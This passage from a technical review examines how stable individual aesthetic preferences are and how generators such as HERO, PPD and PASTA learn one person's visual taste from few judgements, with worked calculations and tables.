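| 0.5 points | 69% | 43% |
| 1 point | 84% | 27% |
| 2 points | 98% | 4% |

Over longer periods, the most detailed evidence comes from Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* They asked 76 people aged 3 to 99 to arrange each of four sets of eight printed pictures from least to most favourite, and to repeat the task two weeks later. Undergraduates' rankings changed the least, but a picture still moved by an average of 1.1 places. The average was 1.7 places for elderly people and 2.1 for children under seven, compared with 2.6 for random rankings.

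Pugach and colleagues also report an average correlation of only 0.27 between the two rankings. This is hard to reconcile with an average move of 1.4 places across all participants, which would normally go with a correlation of about 0.65. The higher figure is also closer to what other studies have found:

| Time between ratings | Pictures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes (Pombo and colleagues) | Varied photographs | About 0.9 |
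| One week (Leder and colleagues) | Faces | 0.80 |
| One week (Leder and colleagues) | Abstract paintings | 0.71 |
| Up to two weeks (Hayashi and colleagues) | Art, fashion and landscapes | 0.57 to 0.59 |
| About five months (McManus and colleagues, cited by Pugach and colleagues) | Geometric shapes | 0.6 to 0.7 |

The studies used different people and pictures, so the table can't show exactly how consistency changes with time. It suggests that much of the loss of consistency happens within days and that a good deal of taste then lasts for months. There is very little evidence about stability over years, though Pugach and colleagues mention a study in which four adults kept fairly consistent preferences among rectangles for about two years.

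Ranking itself may also add instability. In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, a study of life values, people gave steadier answers when asked for only the best and worst items in a set.

It is unclear whether art training makes people more consistent. In *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* (Reymond, Pelowski and colleagues, 2020), 75 students of art history or design and 72 psychology students rated paintings after seeing them for a tenth of a second, then again with unlimited time. For paintings in their original colours, the two ratings correlated at 0.69 for the art students and 0.83 for the psychology students.

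The viewing time changed, so this isn't a clean test of stability. The art students may have revised their first impressions more once they could look properly. If so, an artist who clicks quickly through hundreds of drafts may be recording judgements she would later change. Reymond and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which experts were more consistent than laypeople, but participants in that study judged how complex artworks were, not how much they liked them.

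### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose a person has a fixed preference for every pair of pictures, and each answer she gives matches it with probability q, independently of her other answers. The chance that she answers the same way twice is:

q² + (1 − q)²

If q, the chance that an artist's answer matches her fixed preference, is 80%, she gives the same answer when asked the same question again 68% of the time. A perfect learner always predicts her fixed preference, so it matches her next answer 80% of the time, and no learner can do better on average.

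A predictor can match a person's choices more often than she matches them herself when asked again, because her inconsistency enters once when her choice is compared with a prediction and twice when two of her own choices are compared. This fits a finding by Abe and colleagues that the AI systems' prediction errors were smaller than the changes in participants' own ratings over time.

A similar ceiling applies to numerical ratings. If the noise is independent each time, the highest possible correlation between predictions and a person's ratings is the square root of her retest correlation. That gives 0.75 for the art ratings collected by Hayashi and colleagues and 0.84 for the abstract paintings in the study by Leder and colleagues. Recommender-system researchers call this ceiling the "magic barrier", a concept that Jasberg and Sizov (2017) develop in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*.

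Without repeat ratings from the same people, nobody can tell how close a predictor is to the highest accuracy it could reach. This applies to the 66% accuracy for newcomers in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*.

### How much 200 choices can reveal

The probability q also limits how much a learner can find out from each answer. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A choice between two pictures can carry at most one bit, and inconsistency reduces this. Claude Shannon's information theory gives the maximum:

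I = 1 + q · log₂(q) + (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q)

| Answers that match a fixed taste | Same answer twice | Bits per choice | Bits from 200 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 54.5% | 0.07 | 13 |
| 80% | 68.0% | 0.28 | 56 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.71 | 143 |

At six seconds each, 200 choices take 20 minutes. Thirteen bits could single out one taste from about 8,000, but *Personalize at Test Time* describes a person with 50 weights. That is about a quarter of a bit per weight, too little to establish whether each weight is above or below average. Fifty-six bits would be roughly enough for that, but would leave almost nothing to show how far each weight is from average.

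An artist's choice between two pictures carries less information if the learner could already guess it. Suppose her answers match her taste 80% of the time. If the learner is already 90% sure which picture she prefers, her choice carries about 0.10 bits, compared with 0.28 if the learner thought either preference equally likely. Pairs that nearly everyone would judge the same way are therefore a poor use of her time.

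The 13-bit figure also applies only if she is equally unsure about every pair. If she guesses on half of them and matches her taste 80% of the time on the rest, her average is still 65%, but 200 choices can carry up to 28 bits. To get all of that information, the learner needs to know which pairs she guessed on.

The learner can start from average taste, as *Undertone* does. This saves a lot of work for faces but much less for abstract paintings.

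### Finding the intent by making the work

These calculations assume that the answers reflect a fixed preference. R. G. Collingwood's *The Principles of Art* (1938) gives a reason to doubt this for a work in progress. In his account, a craftsman knows the result he wants before he makes it, as a joiner knows the size of a table before cutting the wood. An artist expressing an emotion starts with only a vague sense that she feels something and discovers what it is by expressing it, so she can't plan the result in advance. Collingwood accepts that one object can be both craft and art, so a portrait painter might plan the likeness and discover the rest while painting.

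Donald Schön made a related argument about design in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). In his best-known example, an architecture teacher helps a student who is stuck fitting a school to a sloping site. The teacher sketches a possible layout, notices consequences he hadn't planned, and uses them to decide what to draw next. Schön describes this as a conversation with the situation, in which the designer's understanding of the problem changes along with the drawing.

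Moussa (2026), who writes about generative art, describes in *LLMs don't have Taste Buds* how he starts work without a goal. He follows a desire to "see what could be" and thinks having to justify every step would inhibit him. He has struggled to use AI agents creatively because they need guidance towards a goal.

Suppose the painter is looking through her pictures of cold harbours and notices one with a single lit window. She realises the picture is about the people who stayed behind, and starts rejecting empty harbours she would have kept an hour earlier. Her earlier choices reflected her taste at the time, but a model trained on them would now steer her away from the picture she wants.

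### Preferences that form when someone asks

People who aren't making anything can also form preferences on the spot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research on this. For example, people sometimes choose A over B but rate B higher, and their choices can depend on the wording of a question or the order of the options. The psychologist Paul Slovic concluded that people often build a preference from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, rather than recalling one they already hold.

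Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such constructed preferences from answers that reflect no preference. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. But if her answers depend on which option comes first, the model learns an effect of the questionnaire's ordering. Their tests used ratings of text. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from one or more of their datasets, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

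The order in which people see pictures may affect their ratings too, particularly when the pictures are similar. Pombo and colleagues found that order made no difference to beauty ratings of varied photographs. But when people rated how squashed each ellipse in a series looked, every extra point they gave one ellipse raised their rating of the next by 0.22 points. An artist's forty drafts of one harbour are similar to each other, like the ellipses, so order may affect how they are rated.

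### Stable standards without words

The opposing view is that artists apply stable standards they can't put into words. An illustrator who calls a picture "dead" may be using the same test every time, even if she could never write it down. Moussa's account also partly supports this view, since he describes a taste built up over years that he can hardly explain.

Broad leanings seem very steady. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) measured how much 553 people preferred abstract to figurative art in the LAPIS dataset. When the researchers split the artworks into two halves, people's leanings in one half correlated at 0.96 with their leanings in the other. This shows consistency across pictures rather than over time, but Van Geert reports that people's preferences for order and complexity were also highly reliable over two months.

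Pugach and colleagues review two findings that suggest such standards don't depend on remembering past answers. People with Alzheimer's disease remembered images much less well than healthy people of the same age, but judged many kinds of picture about as consistently, though not photographs of faces. In another study, researchers shifted people's preferences by showing them certain images repeatedly, but the preferences returned to their earlier pattern within a week.

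A person's taste may be stable but apply to only one kind of picture. Pugach and colleagues used paintings and photographs of the same people and places, yet each participant's rankings of the painted and photographed portraits agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Hayashi and colleagues tried to predict people's ratings in one domain, such as fashion, from their ratings in another, such as art. Their best method reached a correlation of 0.28, about 60% of what a model achieved using ratings from the domain being predicted. An illustrator's photographs may therefore be a poor guide to her taste in charcoal drawings.

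### What repeated ratings would show

If an artist rated the same drafts several times while she worked, the three accounts would predict different results:

| | Stable unspoken standards | Intent forms during the making | Preferences form when someone asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How her ratings change | At random | Towards drafts that suit the new aim | With the wording, order and neighbouring pictures |
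| Effect of averaging her ratings | Brings out her standard | Mixes old aims with new ones | Helps only if the context varies |
| How well early ratings predict her final choice | As well as late ones | Worse than late ones | Well only if the context stays the same |

Existing studies provide only limited evidence. In Pombo and colleagues' experiment, the average change was close to zero, as expected from random variation, but the participants were viewers with no work in progress. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes one annotator who rated AI-generated images for how well they represented a community, then rated some of them again six months later. The researchers attribute the inconsistencies to a change in the annotator's sensitivity to errors. That looks more like a shifting standard than random noise, but the evidence comes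 from one person, who was judging accuracy rather than beauty.

The accounts can also both be true, one of taste and the other of intent. The painter might love warm colours for decades and still discover what the harbour picture is about only after seeing the lit window. A system could then reuse what it had learned about her taste for each new picture, but it would have to learn her intent again each time, as interactive systems that search for an unspoken intent try to do. If she changes her aim halfway through 200 choices, only the last 100 are about the picture she ends up wanting. At 80% consistency, those 100 choices carry at most 28 bits of information.

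## Fine-tuning a generator on one person's feedback: HERO and personalised DPO

An artist who works out what she wants while looking at drafts can train the generator as she goes. She judges a batch of pictures, a program uses her judgements to adjust the generator's weights, and the adjusted generator makes the next batch. Her judgements are about the picture she is making, and she can change her mind between batches. The main difficulty is the number of judgements needed, because most of the fine-tuning described so far used tens of thousands or more.

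### D3PO: a person in place of the reward model

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, introduced a method called D3PO. It treats each denoising step as an action, as DDPO does, and applies the DPO formula to each one. A person picks the better of two finished pictures. D3PO then assumes that every step towards the chosen picture was better than the matching step towards the rejected one. The loss for step t is:

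L_t = −E [ log σ( β · log(p_θ^w / p_ref^w) − β · log(p_θ^l / p_ref^l) ) ]

Here p_θ^w is the probability that the generator in training takes the step towards the chosen picture, and p_ref^w is the same probability for a reference copy. The superscript l marks the corresponding probabilities for the rejected picture. If β is 1 and training makes the chosen step 10% more likely and the rejected step 10% less likely, the predicted preference rises from 50% to 55%.

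Training on single steps also saves memory. Yang and colleagues estimate that training on the whole path at once would take more than 100 gigabytes of GPU memory.

Because there is no reward model to build, people can train a generator for a quality that no program measures. The team gave Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early generator that often drew malformed hands, the prompt "1 hand". In each of five rounds, people sorted 1,000 pictures into normal and deformed. After each round, the tuned generator became the new reference copy, so the penalty for departing from the original generator got weaker.

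### How HERO uses fewer judgements

HERO, which Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Feedback Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Online Diffusion Model Finetuning*, developed at Sony AI, gets more out of each judgement. One round works like this:

1. The generator makes a batch of pictures, usually 64. The person marks the good ones and picks one of them as the best. The rest count as bad.
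2. A small network learns to turn each picture into a list of numbers. Training makes the good pictures' lists more similar to the best picture's list than the bad pictures' lists are.
3. Each picture receives a reward equal to the similarity between its list and the best picture's list.
4. DDPO adjusts the generator's weights to make high-reward pictures more likely.
5. The generator makes the next batch from noise close to the noise behind the good pictures. About half of the new pictures start near the noise behind the best one.

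In the second step, the network tries to reduce this loss for each pair of a good and a bad picture:

max(0, 0.5 − s_good + s_bad)

s_good is the good picture's similarity to the best picture, and s_bad is the bad picture's. (The paper prints the two similarities the other way round, which would be right for distances.) If s_good is 0.6 and s_bad is 0.3, the loss is 0.2, and it reaches zero once the gap between them is 0.5.

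For most pictures, the person says only whether they are good or bad, but the learned similarity also distinguishes good pictures that are nearly the best from those that are barely good. To measure this benefit, Hiranaka and colleagues trained one version with a reward of 1 for every good picture and 0 for every bad one. On a task about narcissus flowers, the untuned generator succeeded 40% of the time, the version with 1-or-0 rewards 78% and the full method 91%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the good-or-bad verdicts alone, and the learned similarity added 13 percentage points.

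The fifth step works because a picture's starting noise influences what it becomes. If the illustrator approves a picture with the woman on the left, pictures that start from nearby noise will often have her there too. This step speeds up training, but HERO's results then come from both a changed generator and a saved set of starting points. The team measured success on the last batch, which began from those starting points, so the generator might do less well from fresh noise.

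HERO could suit an artist whose aim changes. Each round's rewards depend on the picture chosen as that round's best, so when the painter notices the lit window in one harbour picture, she can choose that picture and redirect the training. But earlier rounds have already changed the model's weights, and she can't steer it towards lit windows in a round where none of the 64 pictures contains one.

### Tasks with a right answer

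Hiranaka and colleagues gave the people judging HERO's pictures written success criteria. The blue rose had to be blue, and there had to be only one, in a vase. The black cat had to sit inside a usable cardboard box without its body passing through the sides. The narcissus had to be the flower rather than the mythological figure, with an accurate reflection in the water. The mountains had to appear through a train window, with no impossible rails.

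For each of these four tasks, three people trained separate copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, giving 512 judgements each. They also judged the pictures from several alternatives. In one, GPT-4 rewrote the prompt. In another, DreamBooth, a method that fine-tunes a generator on a few example pictures, used the four best pictures each person had chosen. In a separate comparison, the team used DDPO with PickScore as the reward. The figures are success rates in percent:

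| Task | Untuned | GPT-4 prompt | DreamBooth | DDPO with PickScore | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue rose | 35 | 48 | 48 | 71 | 81 |
| Black cat | 42 | 37 | 45 | 56 | 75 |
| Narcissus | 41 | 28 | 85 | 62 | 91 |
| Mountains | 41 | 94 | 92 | 38 | 99.5 |

HERO did best on every task, though it beat DreamBooth only narrowly on two. PickScore did not help with the train window. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that people generally prefer a landscape without a window in the way, so this is another case where average taste conflicts with a request.

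HERO's success rate at generating normal hands was 34.2% after 1,152 judgements, compared with 33.3% for D3PO after about 5,000. The HERO team therefore describes its method as more than four times as efficient. That ratio is approximate, because the team took D3PO's figure from the D3PO paper, and different people decided what counted as a normal hand in each study.

These are impressive gains for so few judgements, but they are little evidence that a generator can learn taste, because a written checklist could replace the person in all of these tasks. Flow-GRPO later got very high scores on object counts, colours and positions using a program instead of a person to judge the images.

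### Green mountains and snowy mountains

HERO's evidence about taste comes from two of the people who trained it on the mountain prompt, one of whom preferred green scenery and the other snow. The team then gave both generators a new prompt about a hiker looking at mountains from a hilltop. The first person's generator produced green scenes, and the second person's produced snowy ones.

This suggests that a preference learned on one prompt can carry over to a related one. But the evidence is a set of example pictures, and the team reused each person's saved starting noise, which may have encoded some of the preference. "Green" and "snowy" are also easy to type into a prompt. A harder test would use a preference like the illustrator's dislike of "dead" pictures.

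Transfer has been tested more thoroughly for safety. After someone trained HERO on a single prompt to avoid nudity, the share of safe pictures on 14 other risky prompts rose from 57.5% to 87.0%, again using the saved noise. Nudity is much easier to recognise consistently than a lifeless picture, so taste may not transfer as well.

### One generator for many users

Training a separate generator for each person takes a lot of compute, and each one has to be stored. *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces PPD, a method that instead trains one generator that takes a description of the user as an extra input.

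A new user supplies four choices, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred picture and a rejected one. PPD feeds these to an existing model that reads images and text, and uses a list of numbers from inside that model as the user's vector. New layers in the generator combine this vector with the prompt. PPD trains only these layers, using the Diffusion-DPO loss on about 800,000 choices from Pick-a-Pic.

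Each training choice comes with the vector of the person who made it, so the ideal generator now depends on the user u as well as the prompt c:

p(x | c, u) ∝ p_ref(x | c) · exp( r(x, c, u) / β )

Suppose the original generator makes pictures A and B equally often. Ana's reward is 1 point higher for A, and Ben's is 1 point higher for B. With β at 1, and counting only these two pictures, each gets their preferred picture 73% of the time. Ordinary DPO would treat their choices as a tie.

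It is unclear whether four choices contain enough information about a user's taste. Dang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of 300 users a vector came from, and the right user was among its top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. But Pick-a-Pic users mostly wrote their own prompts, so the classifier could recognise someone who always asks for dragons by the subject alone, regardless of which pictures of dragons she prefers.

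#### Simulated users

The team first tested PPD on three simulated users, each of which was a scoring program: CLIP for fit to the prompt, the LAION aesthetic score, and HPS v2. These users had simple labels instead of vectors drawn from four choices. The same programs then judged the results, so the table shows how often each program gave PPD's picture the higher score:

| Simulated user | Against the untuned generator | Against ordinary Diffusion-DPO |
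|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.8% | 56.0% |
| LAION aesthetic score | 90.4% | 87.0% |
| HPS v2 | 93.1% | 79.5% |

Generators fine-tuned separately for each program scored higher still. The shared generator achieved between 54% and 77% of their rise in average score. Mixing two users' labels gave pictures with intermediate scores. This shows that one generator can serve several standards, but the programs are perfectly consistent, and the generator was told which one to satisfy.

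#### Real users

For real people, the team used 277 Pick-a-Pic users from the training data and 192 new ones. PPD's pictures beat those of the untuned generator, Stable Cascade, 83% of the time for known users and 78% for new ones. (The paper's abstract gives 76% for new users.)

GPT-4o used each user's four examples to choose the winner of each pair, and the users never saw these pictures. The team discarded pairs where GPT-4o's choice changed with the order of the pictures. When tested on users' real choices, this procedure agreed with the user 83% of the time, compared with about 77% for *Personalize at Test Time* on Pick-a-Pic. The figure may be higher because discarding inconsistent answers removed the hardest pairs.

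The larger problem is that the win rate is measured against an untuned generator. Training on 800,000 choices would probably make the pictures more popular with almost everyone, and the win rate doesn't separate this general improvement from adaptation to individual taste. In the PAMELA viewer study, almost half of the improvement also appeared when the prompts had been optimised for someone else. The equivalent test here would give the generator another user's vector and measure how far the win rate fell.

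### How many judgements it takes

The last column of this table assumes six seconds per judgement:

| Method and aim | Judgements | People | Time in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3PO, fit to the prompt | 40,000 | 16 | 67 hours |
| D3PO, safer pictures | 10,000 | 2, one of them checking | 17 hours |
| D3PO, normal hands | 5,000 | Not stated | 8 hours |
| HERO, normal hands | 1,152 | 1 | 1.9 hours |
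| HERO, each of the other four tasks | 512 | 1 per copy | 51 minutes |
| PPD, a new user | 4 | 1 | 24 seconds |

HERO's 51 minutes cover a single prompt, with some transfer to related ones. PPD can cover every prompt with its 24 seconds only because thousands of other people had already made 800,000 choices. A new user's four choices carry at most four bits of information, enough to distinguish 16 kinds of taste, so PPD has to infer most of that user's taste from people who seem similar. This puts people with unusual taste at a disadvantage, as it does with PAMELA.

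An artist using HERO also has to wait between batches. On the hand task, training on all 20 denoising steps took almost ten minutes per round, while training on only the last few took about two and a half. But the late steps mainly determine colour and texture, so HERO may depend on its reused starting noise for much of a picture's composition.

### What changing the weights adds to a prompt

In the mountain task, GPT-4's new prompt raised success from 41% to 94% with no human judgements. When a prompt can describe what the user wants and the generator can follow it, fine-tuning is hardly worth the effort. But rewriting the prompt made the cat and narcissus results worse. If a generator rarely draws a correct reflection, a longer description of the reflection may not help, whereas fine-tuning can make correct reflections common.

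This only partly tested prompt optimisation, because GPT-4 didn't use the person's verdicts to improve its wording, whereas PAMELA's system uses predicted ratings to do so. Dang and colleagues also tried adding a written profile of the user's taste to the prompt. In their examples, the generator often followed the profile and neglected the subject of the picture. *Sell It Before You Make It* (2025), a paper on AI-generated products for online shops, likewise concludes that text prompts can't fully convey a person's implicit visual preferences.

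One risk of fine-tuning on one person's feedback is narrow output. Hiranaka and colleagues found that starting more pictures from the best picture's noise can speed up training but may reduce variety. When every picture in the cat task started from that noise, training was unstable at first, and average success ended at 71% instead of 75%. An artist who picks a best picture too early might spend the next seven rounds looking at variations of it.

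If the painter trains a generator on her cold harbour, her next picture may also come out cold, even if she doesn't want it to. HERO makes this easy to undo because it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small correction to the original weights without changing the weights themselves. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. She could use a separate correction for each project and remove it afterwards.

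Overfitting is another risk, because a few pictures share accidental features as well as the wanted ones. If the best picture of a woman at a window happens to include a red cup, HERO's similarity score may reward red cups. DreamBooth has even fewer examples. In a test of eight combinations of training and generation prompts for the narcissus task, its success rate ranged from 43% to 96%. Most combinations scored above 90%, so four well-chosen pictures can be enough, but the result depended heavily on prompt wording unrelated to the person's taste.

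Neither HERO's developers nor Dang and colleagues report how fatigue affected people's judgements. Fatigue could be especially harmful in HERO, because a single choice of the best picture sets the rewards for the whole batch and the starting noise for about half of the next one. A tired artist choosing among 64 similar harbours could easily pick a different favourite ten minutes later.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

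Asking better questions can reduce the work of giving feedback. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2025) choose the comparisons that should reveal most about a person's preferences. They report that adapting a generator to a user's style took fewer questions than when the comparisons were chosen at random. PPD picks its four examples at random, and Dang and colleagues suggest choosing them actively as a next step.

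*PAPA* (Sarkar, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) continues HERO's approach of adapting a diffusion model to one user during the interaction. According to the project's code page, the model is fine-tuned on generated samples at each step of the interaction.

Other successors, like PPD, describe the user to a shared generator. *PrefGen* (2025) addresses the dragon problem by testing separately which of the numbers describing a user identify her and which reflect her taste. It also uses questions about preferences to train the model that reads her examples, whereas PPD uses an existing model unchanged.

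*Premier* (2026) learns a vector for each user and combines it with each part of the prompt, so the same taste can affect "harbour" and "sky" differently. According to the paper, using LoRA to make a generator respond to such vectors may harm its original performance.

*PIPE* (Ryu, Hsu and colleagues) describes each person's taste as a weighted mix of a few base user types, which leaves much less to learn. 200 fairly consistent choices can carry 56 bits. If there were eight types, that would allow seven bits per weight, compared with about one bit for each of the 50 weights in *Personalize at Test Time*.

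### Artistic styles and working artists

In the Stanford student project *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models using Human Utility Optimization and Low-Rank Adaptation*, Yin, Zhang and Zhang fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with rank-8 LoRAs to try to fit it to niche artistic styles, and compared several training methods. The average PickScore rose from 21.25 for the untuned generator to 21.34 with Diffusion-DPO and 21.80 with Diffusion-KTO, which learns from separate likes and dislikes instead of pairs. A method that generates some of its own comparisons reached 21.95.

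This is minor evidence, and it concerns average taste despite the project's aim. The students derived the likes and dislikes from the dataset's aesthetic scores and evaluated the results with PickScore. No artist took part, and the students left a planned study with human viewers for later. Still, learning from separate likes and dislikes would be convenient for an illustrator who rejects drafts one at a time rather than comparing them in pairs.

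Neither Hiranaka and colleagues nor Dang and colleagues tested their methods with practising artists working on their own pictures. A useful trial would have two artists each train a copy of the same generator on the same prompt. Both copies would make pictures from fresh noise for new prompts, and each artist would choose between the pictures without knowing which copy made them. If each artist preferred the pictures from her own copy, the training must have captured something specific to each artist, since a general improvement would lead both to prefer the same copy.

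## Finding an image a person cannot describe: PASTA and other interactive systems

HERO needed 512 judgements for one prompt because it changed the generator's weights. A system that doesn't change them only has to find a picture the generator can already make, which may take far fewer judgements. It shows the artist some pictures and uses her choice to decide what to show next.

### A session with PASTA

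Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation*, describe a Google system called PASTA, which they first posted in December 2024. The user types a short prompt, and the session then runs for five rounds. Each round works like this:

1. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads the record of the session and writes 25 longer versions of the prompt. They fall into five categories, such as rephrasings, added details or, for a prompt about a dog, different breeds.
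2. A second model scores the 25 versions. The program keeps four high-scoring ones, with at most one from each category.
3. The generator, Stable Diffusion XL, makes four pictures from each version, and the user sees them as four columns.
4. The user picks the column that contains the best picture. She never sees the longer prompts.

If a user starts with "an image of love", the system might first offer an old couple on a bench, a mother with a baby, two swans and some red abstract shapes. If the user picks the couple, the reason could be their age, the bench or the autumn light, so the next round might show the couple in a kitchen, in watercolour, from far away, and as a close-up of their hands. If she picks the hands, later rounds can vary the light and the table they rest on. She might end with two old hands on a kitchen table in the morning, without having written any of those words.

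Nabati and colleagues publish sessions that start from the prompt "an image of love", but a program simulated the users. The simulated users all saw the same first pictures and ended with clearly different styles and subjects. The human raters were told to avoid generic prompts and to write, for example, "an ancient Egyptian temple with hieroglyphs" rather than "a temple", so the evidence from people concerns much more specific requests than "an image of love".

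Choosing one of four columns five times provides at most 10 bits of information, enough to single out one of 1,024 possibilities. PASTA therefore has to learn mostly from other people's sessions, as PPD does.

### Planning for the last round

The model that scores the prompts is a value function. It estimates how satisfied the user will be at the end of the fifth round, given the session so far and a candidate prompt. A prompt can therefore score well even if its pictures aren't the most attractive now, as long as the user's reaction to them tends to lead to better pictures later.

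Training makes the estimates for successive rounds agree with each other:

q(h_t, P_t) ≈ r_t + v(h_{t+1})

Here h_t is the session up to round t, P_t is the set of four prompts, and q is their estimated value. The reward r_t is zero until the last round, and v is the value of the session after the user's choice. So satisfaction in round five raises the value of the round-four prompts that led to it, then of the round-three prompts, and so on back to the first round.

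The recorded sessions used randomly selected prompts, so an ordinary average would underestimate what a good choice of prompts can achieve. The training method, implicit Q-learning, weights v towards the better results. If two equally common sets of prompts have values of 0.4 and 0.8, their average is 0.6, but v is 0.76 when the setting that controls the weighting is 0.9.

PASTA's value for a set of four prompts is the average of their separate values. Four nearly identical prompts could therefore score as highly as four different ones, though the user's choice among them would reveal almost nothing. The limit of one prompt per category prevents this.

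### Real raters and simulated ones

About 100 paid raters completed more than 7,000 sessions. Nabati and colleagues then built a user simulator and generated over 30,000 more.

The simulator assumes that people belong to a small number of types. For each type, a network scores how well a column of pictures suits the prompt, and the scores give the probability of each choice:

P(column i) = exp(r_i) / Σ_j exp(r_j)

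This extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. The full version also has a scaling factor. If four columns score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the simulated user picks the first 53% of the time, each of the next two 20%, and the last 7%.

Nobody labelled the raters by type, so training alternates between estimating which type best explains each person's choices and adjusting the types to fit those choices better. Suppose one type would pick the column of hands 60% of the time and another type 20%. If both types are equally likely at first, one such choice makes the first type 75% likely, and a second such choice raises that to 90%.

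The simulator also learned from Pick-a-Pic and the HPS v2 data. Its accuracy stopped improving at about 16 types. It predicted about 70% of real raters' choices among four columns, where guessing would give 25%.

To test whether the simulated sessions were useful, the team trained three versions of PASTA, one on real sessions, one on simulated sessions, and one on both. Raters then judged whether each round's pictures were better than the previous round's. The version trained on both did best, and the version trained only on real sessions also did better than untrained Gemini. The version trained only on simulated sessions did slightly worse than untrained Gemini. The team tested the versions at different times and did not assign raters at random, so differences between the groups of raters may have affected the results.

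In a direct comparison of the final pictures, PASTA had an 85% relative improvement over untrained Gemini. If this means that raters chose its pictures 1.85 times as often, PASTA won about 65% of the comparisons. With FLUX as the generator and no retraining, the improvement was 20%, or about 55% of comparisons on the same reading. These are good results for five clicks. But unless the raters had written the prompts themselves, they could judge only how well a picture matched the words, not how well it matched what the writer had left out.

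### Separating the reasons for a choice

Two pictures usually differ in many ways, so a choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered. In *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to identify that difference with hierarchical relevance feedback. The user marks each of eight pictures as liked or disliked. A model that reads images then labels each picture's features, such as art style and mood, and a program looks for labels that are more common among the liked pictures.

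Suppose half of the pictures are watercolours:

| | Watercolour | Other styles |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 3 | 1 |
| Disliked | 1 | 3 |

The program adds 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero, then calculates an odds ratio:

(4 × 4) / (2 × 2) = 4

A ratio above 1 suggests that the user likes watercolour. The program chooses styles for the next prompts at random in proportion to their ratios, so watercolour is now four times as likely as a style with a ratio of 1. The counts accumulate over the session. The program gives a round less weight if nearly all or none of its pictures are watercolours, because such a round provides little information about watercolour.

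The method is hierarchical because it settles its 26 features in three stages: first overall style and mood, then composition and lighting, then details such as texture and saturation. In each round, the model labels only the current stage's features. For the team's example prompt, a knight holding a rose in the ruins, the system settled on watercolour by round 4, a wide view from a low angle by round 9, and warm, dim colours by round 12.

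The list of features is fixed, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't capture unusual qualities. If an illustrator rejects pictures because they look "dead", the list can capture her reaction only if some combination of its 26 features matches it. The list includes "static" as opposed to "dynamic", but a picture of a woman waiting at a window can be completely still without looking dead.

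### A target on the screen and a target in the mind

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 15 people in two ways. In the first test, the target picture stayed on the screen and the participant tried to reproduce it. In the second, participants tried to create an image of their own. Each person completed ten sessions of each test.

The comparison system was APPO, from *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026). It also needs only clicks, but a language model infers the user's preferences from the whole session at once. With the target visible, people using hierarchical feedback were satisfied after 11.2 rounds on average, compared with 13.9 for APPO. Their final pictures were also closer to the target on all three automatic measures. Sessions had a 15-round limit, so many of the APPO sessions probably ended without success.

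This test measures how well a system searches, but it is weak evidence about creative intent. Participants only had to compare each draft with the target image beside it, which anyone else could have done. The team had also generated the targets from detailed written prompts, so words were enough to produce them.

The second test had no target picture to measure likeness against, so only the participant could tell whether a picture was right. Hierarchical feedback again took fewer rounds than APPO. Participants reported less mental effort and frustration with it, and more room for exploration and expression.

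Even this test left out an important part of creative work, because participants were told not to change their preferences during a session. If intent forms while an artist works, that rule excludes the moment when the painter notices the lit window and starts rejecting empty harbours. Google Research's blog post about PASTA, *A collaborative approach to image generation*, likewise starts with a user who has "a perfect image" in mind.

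### Choosing the next question

Adaptive Prompt Elicitation, which Wen and colleagues developed as an alternative to automatic prompt rewriting, varies one feature at a time, whereas hierarchical feedback varies several in each round. Someone who requests an app icon for hiking might see a question about what the main element should be, with pictures of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. The pictures use the same starting noise and nearly the same prompt, so they should differ mainly in that feature. The system adds the answer to a list of requirements that the user can read and edit.

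To choose a question, a language model imagines many complete versions of what the user might want, all consistent with her answers so far. The program uses them to estimate how likely each answer is and how much the feature matters. It then asks the question with the highest value of:

importance × (−Σ p_i · log₂ p_i)

The part in brackets is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is highest when all the answers are equally likely, and zero when one answer is certain.

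For the painter's harbour, the program might consider these two questions:

| Question | Estimated answers | Uncertainty | Importance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of boat? | Four kinds, 25% each | 2 bits | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Are there people? | Yes 50%, no 50% | 1 bit | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The program asks about people because the answer affects the picture more, even though it carries less information. If the painter had already asked for a deserted quay, the estimate might be a 90% chance of no people. The uncertainty would then be 0.47 bits and the score 0.38, so the program would ask about the boat instead.

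The weakness is that the probabilities come from a language model's estimate of what people usually want. If the model gives a 99% probability that a harbour like this has no lit window, a question about the window scores only 0.06, even with an importance of 0.8, so the program would probably never ask it. The painter could add the window to the list of requirements herself, but only if she had already thought of it.

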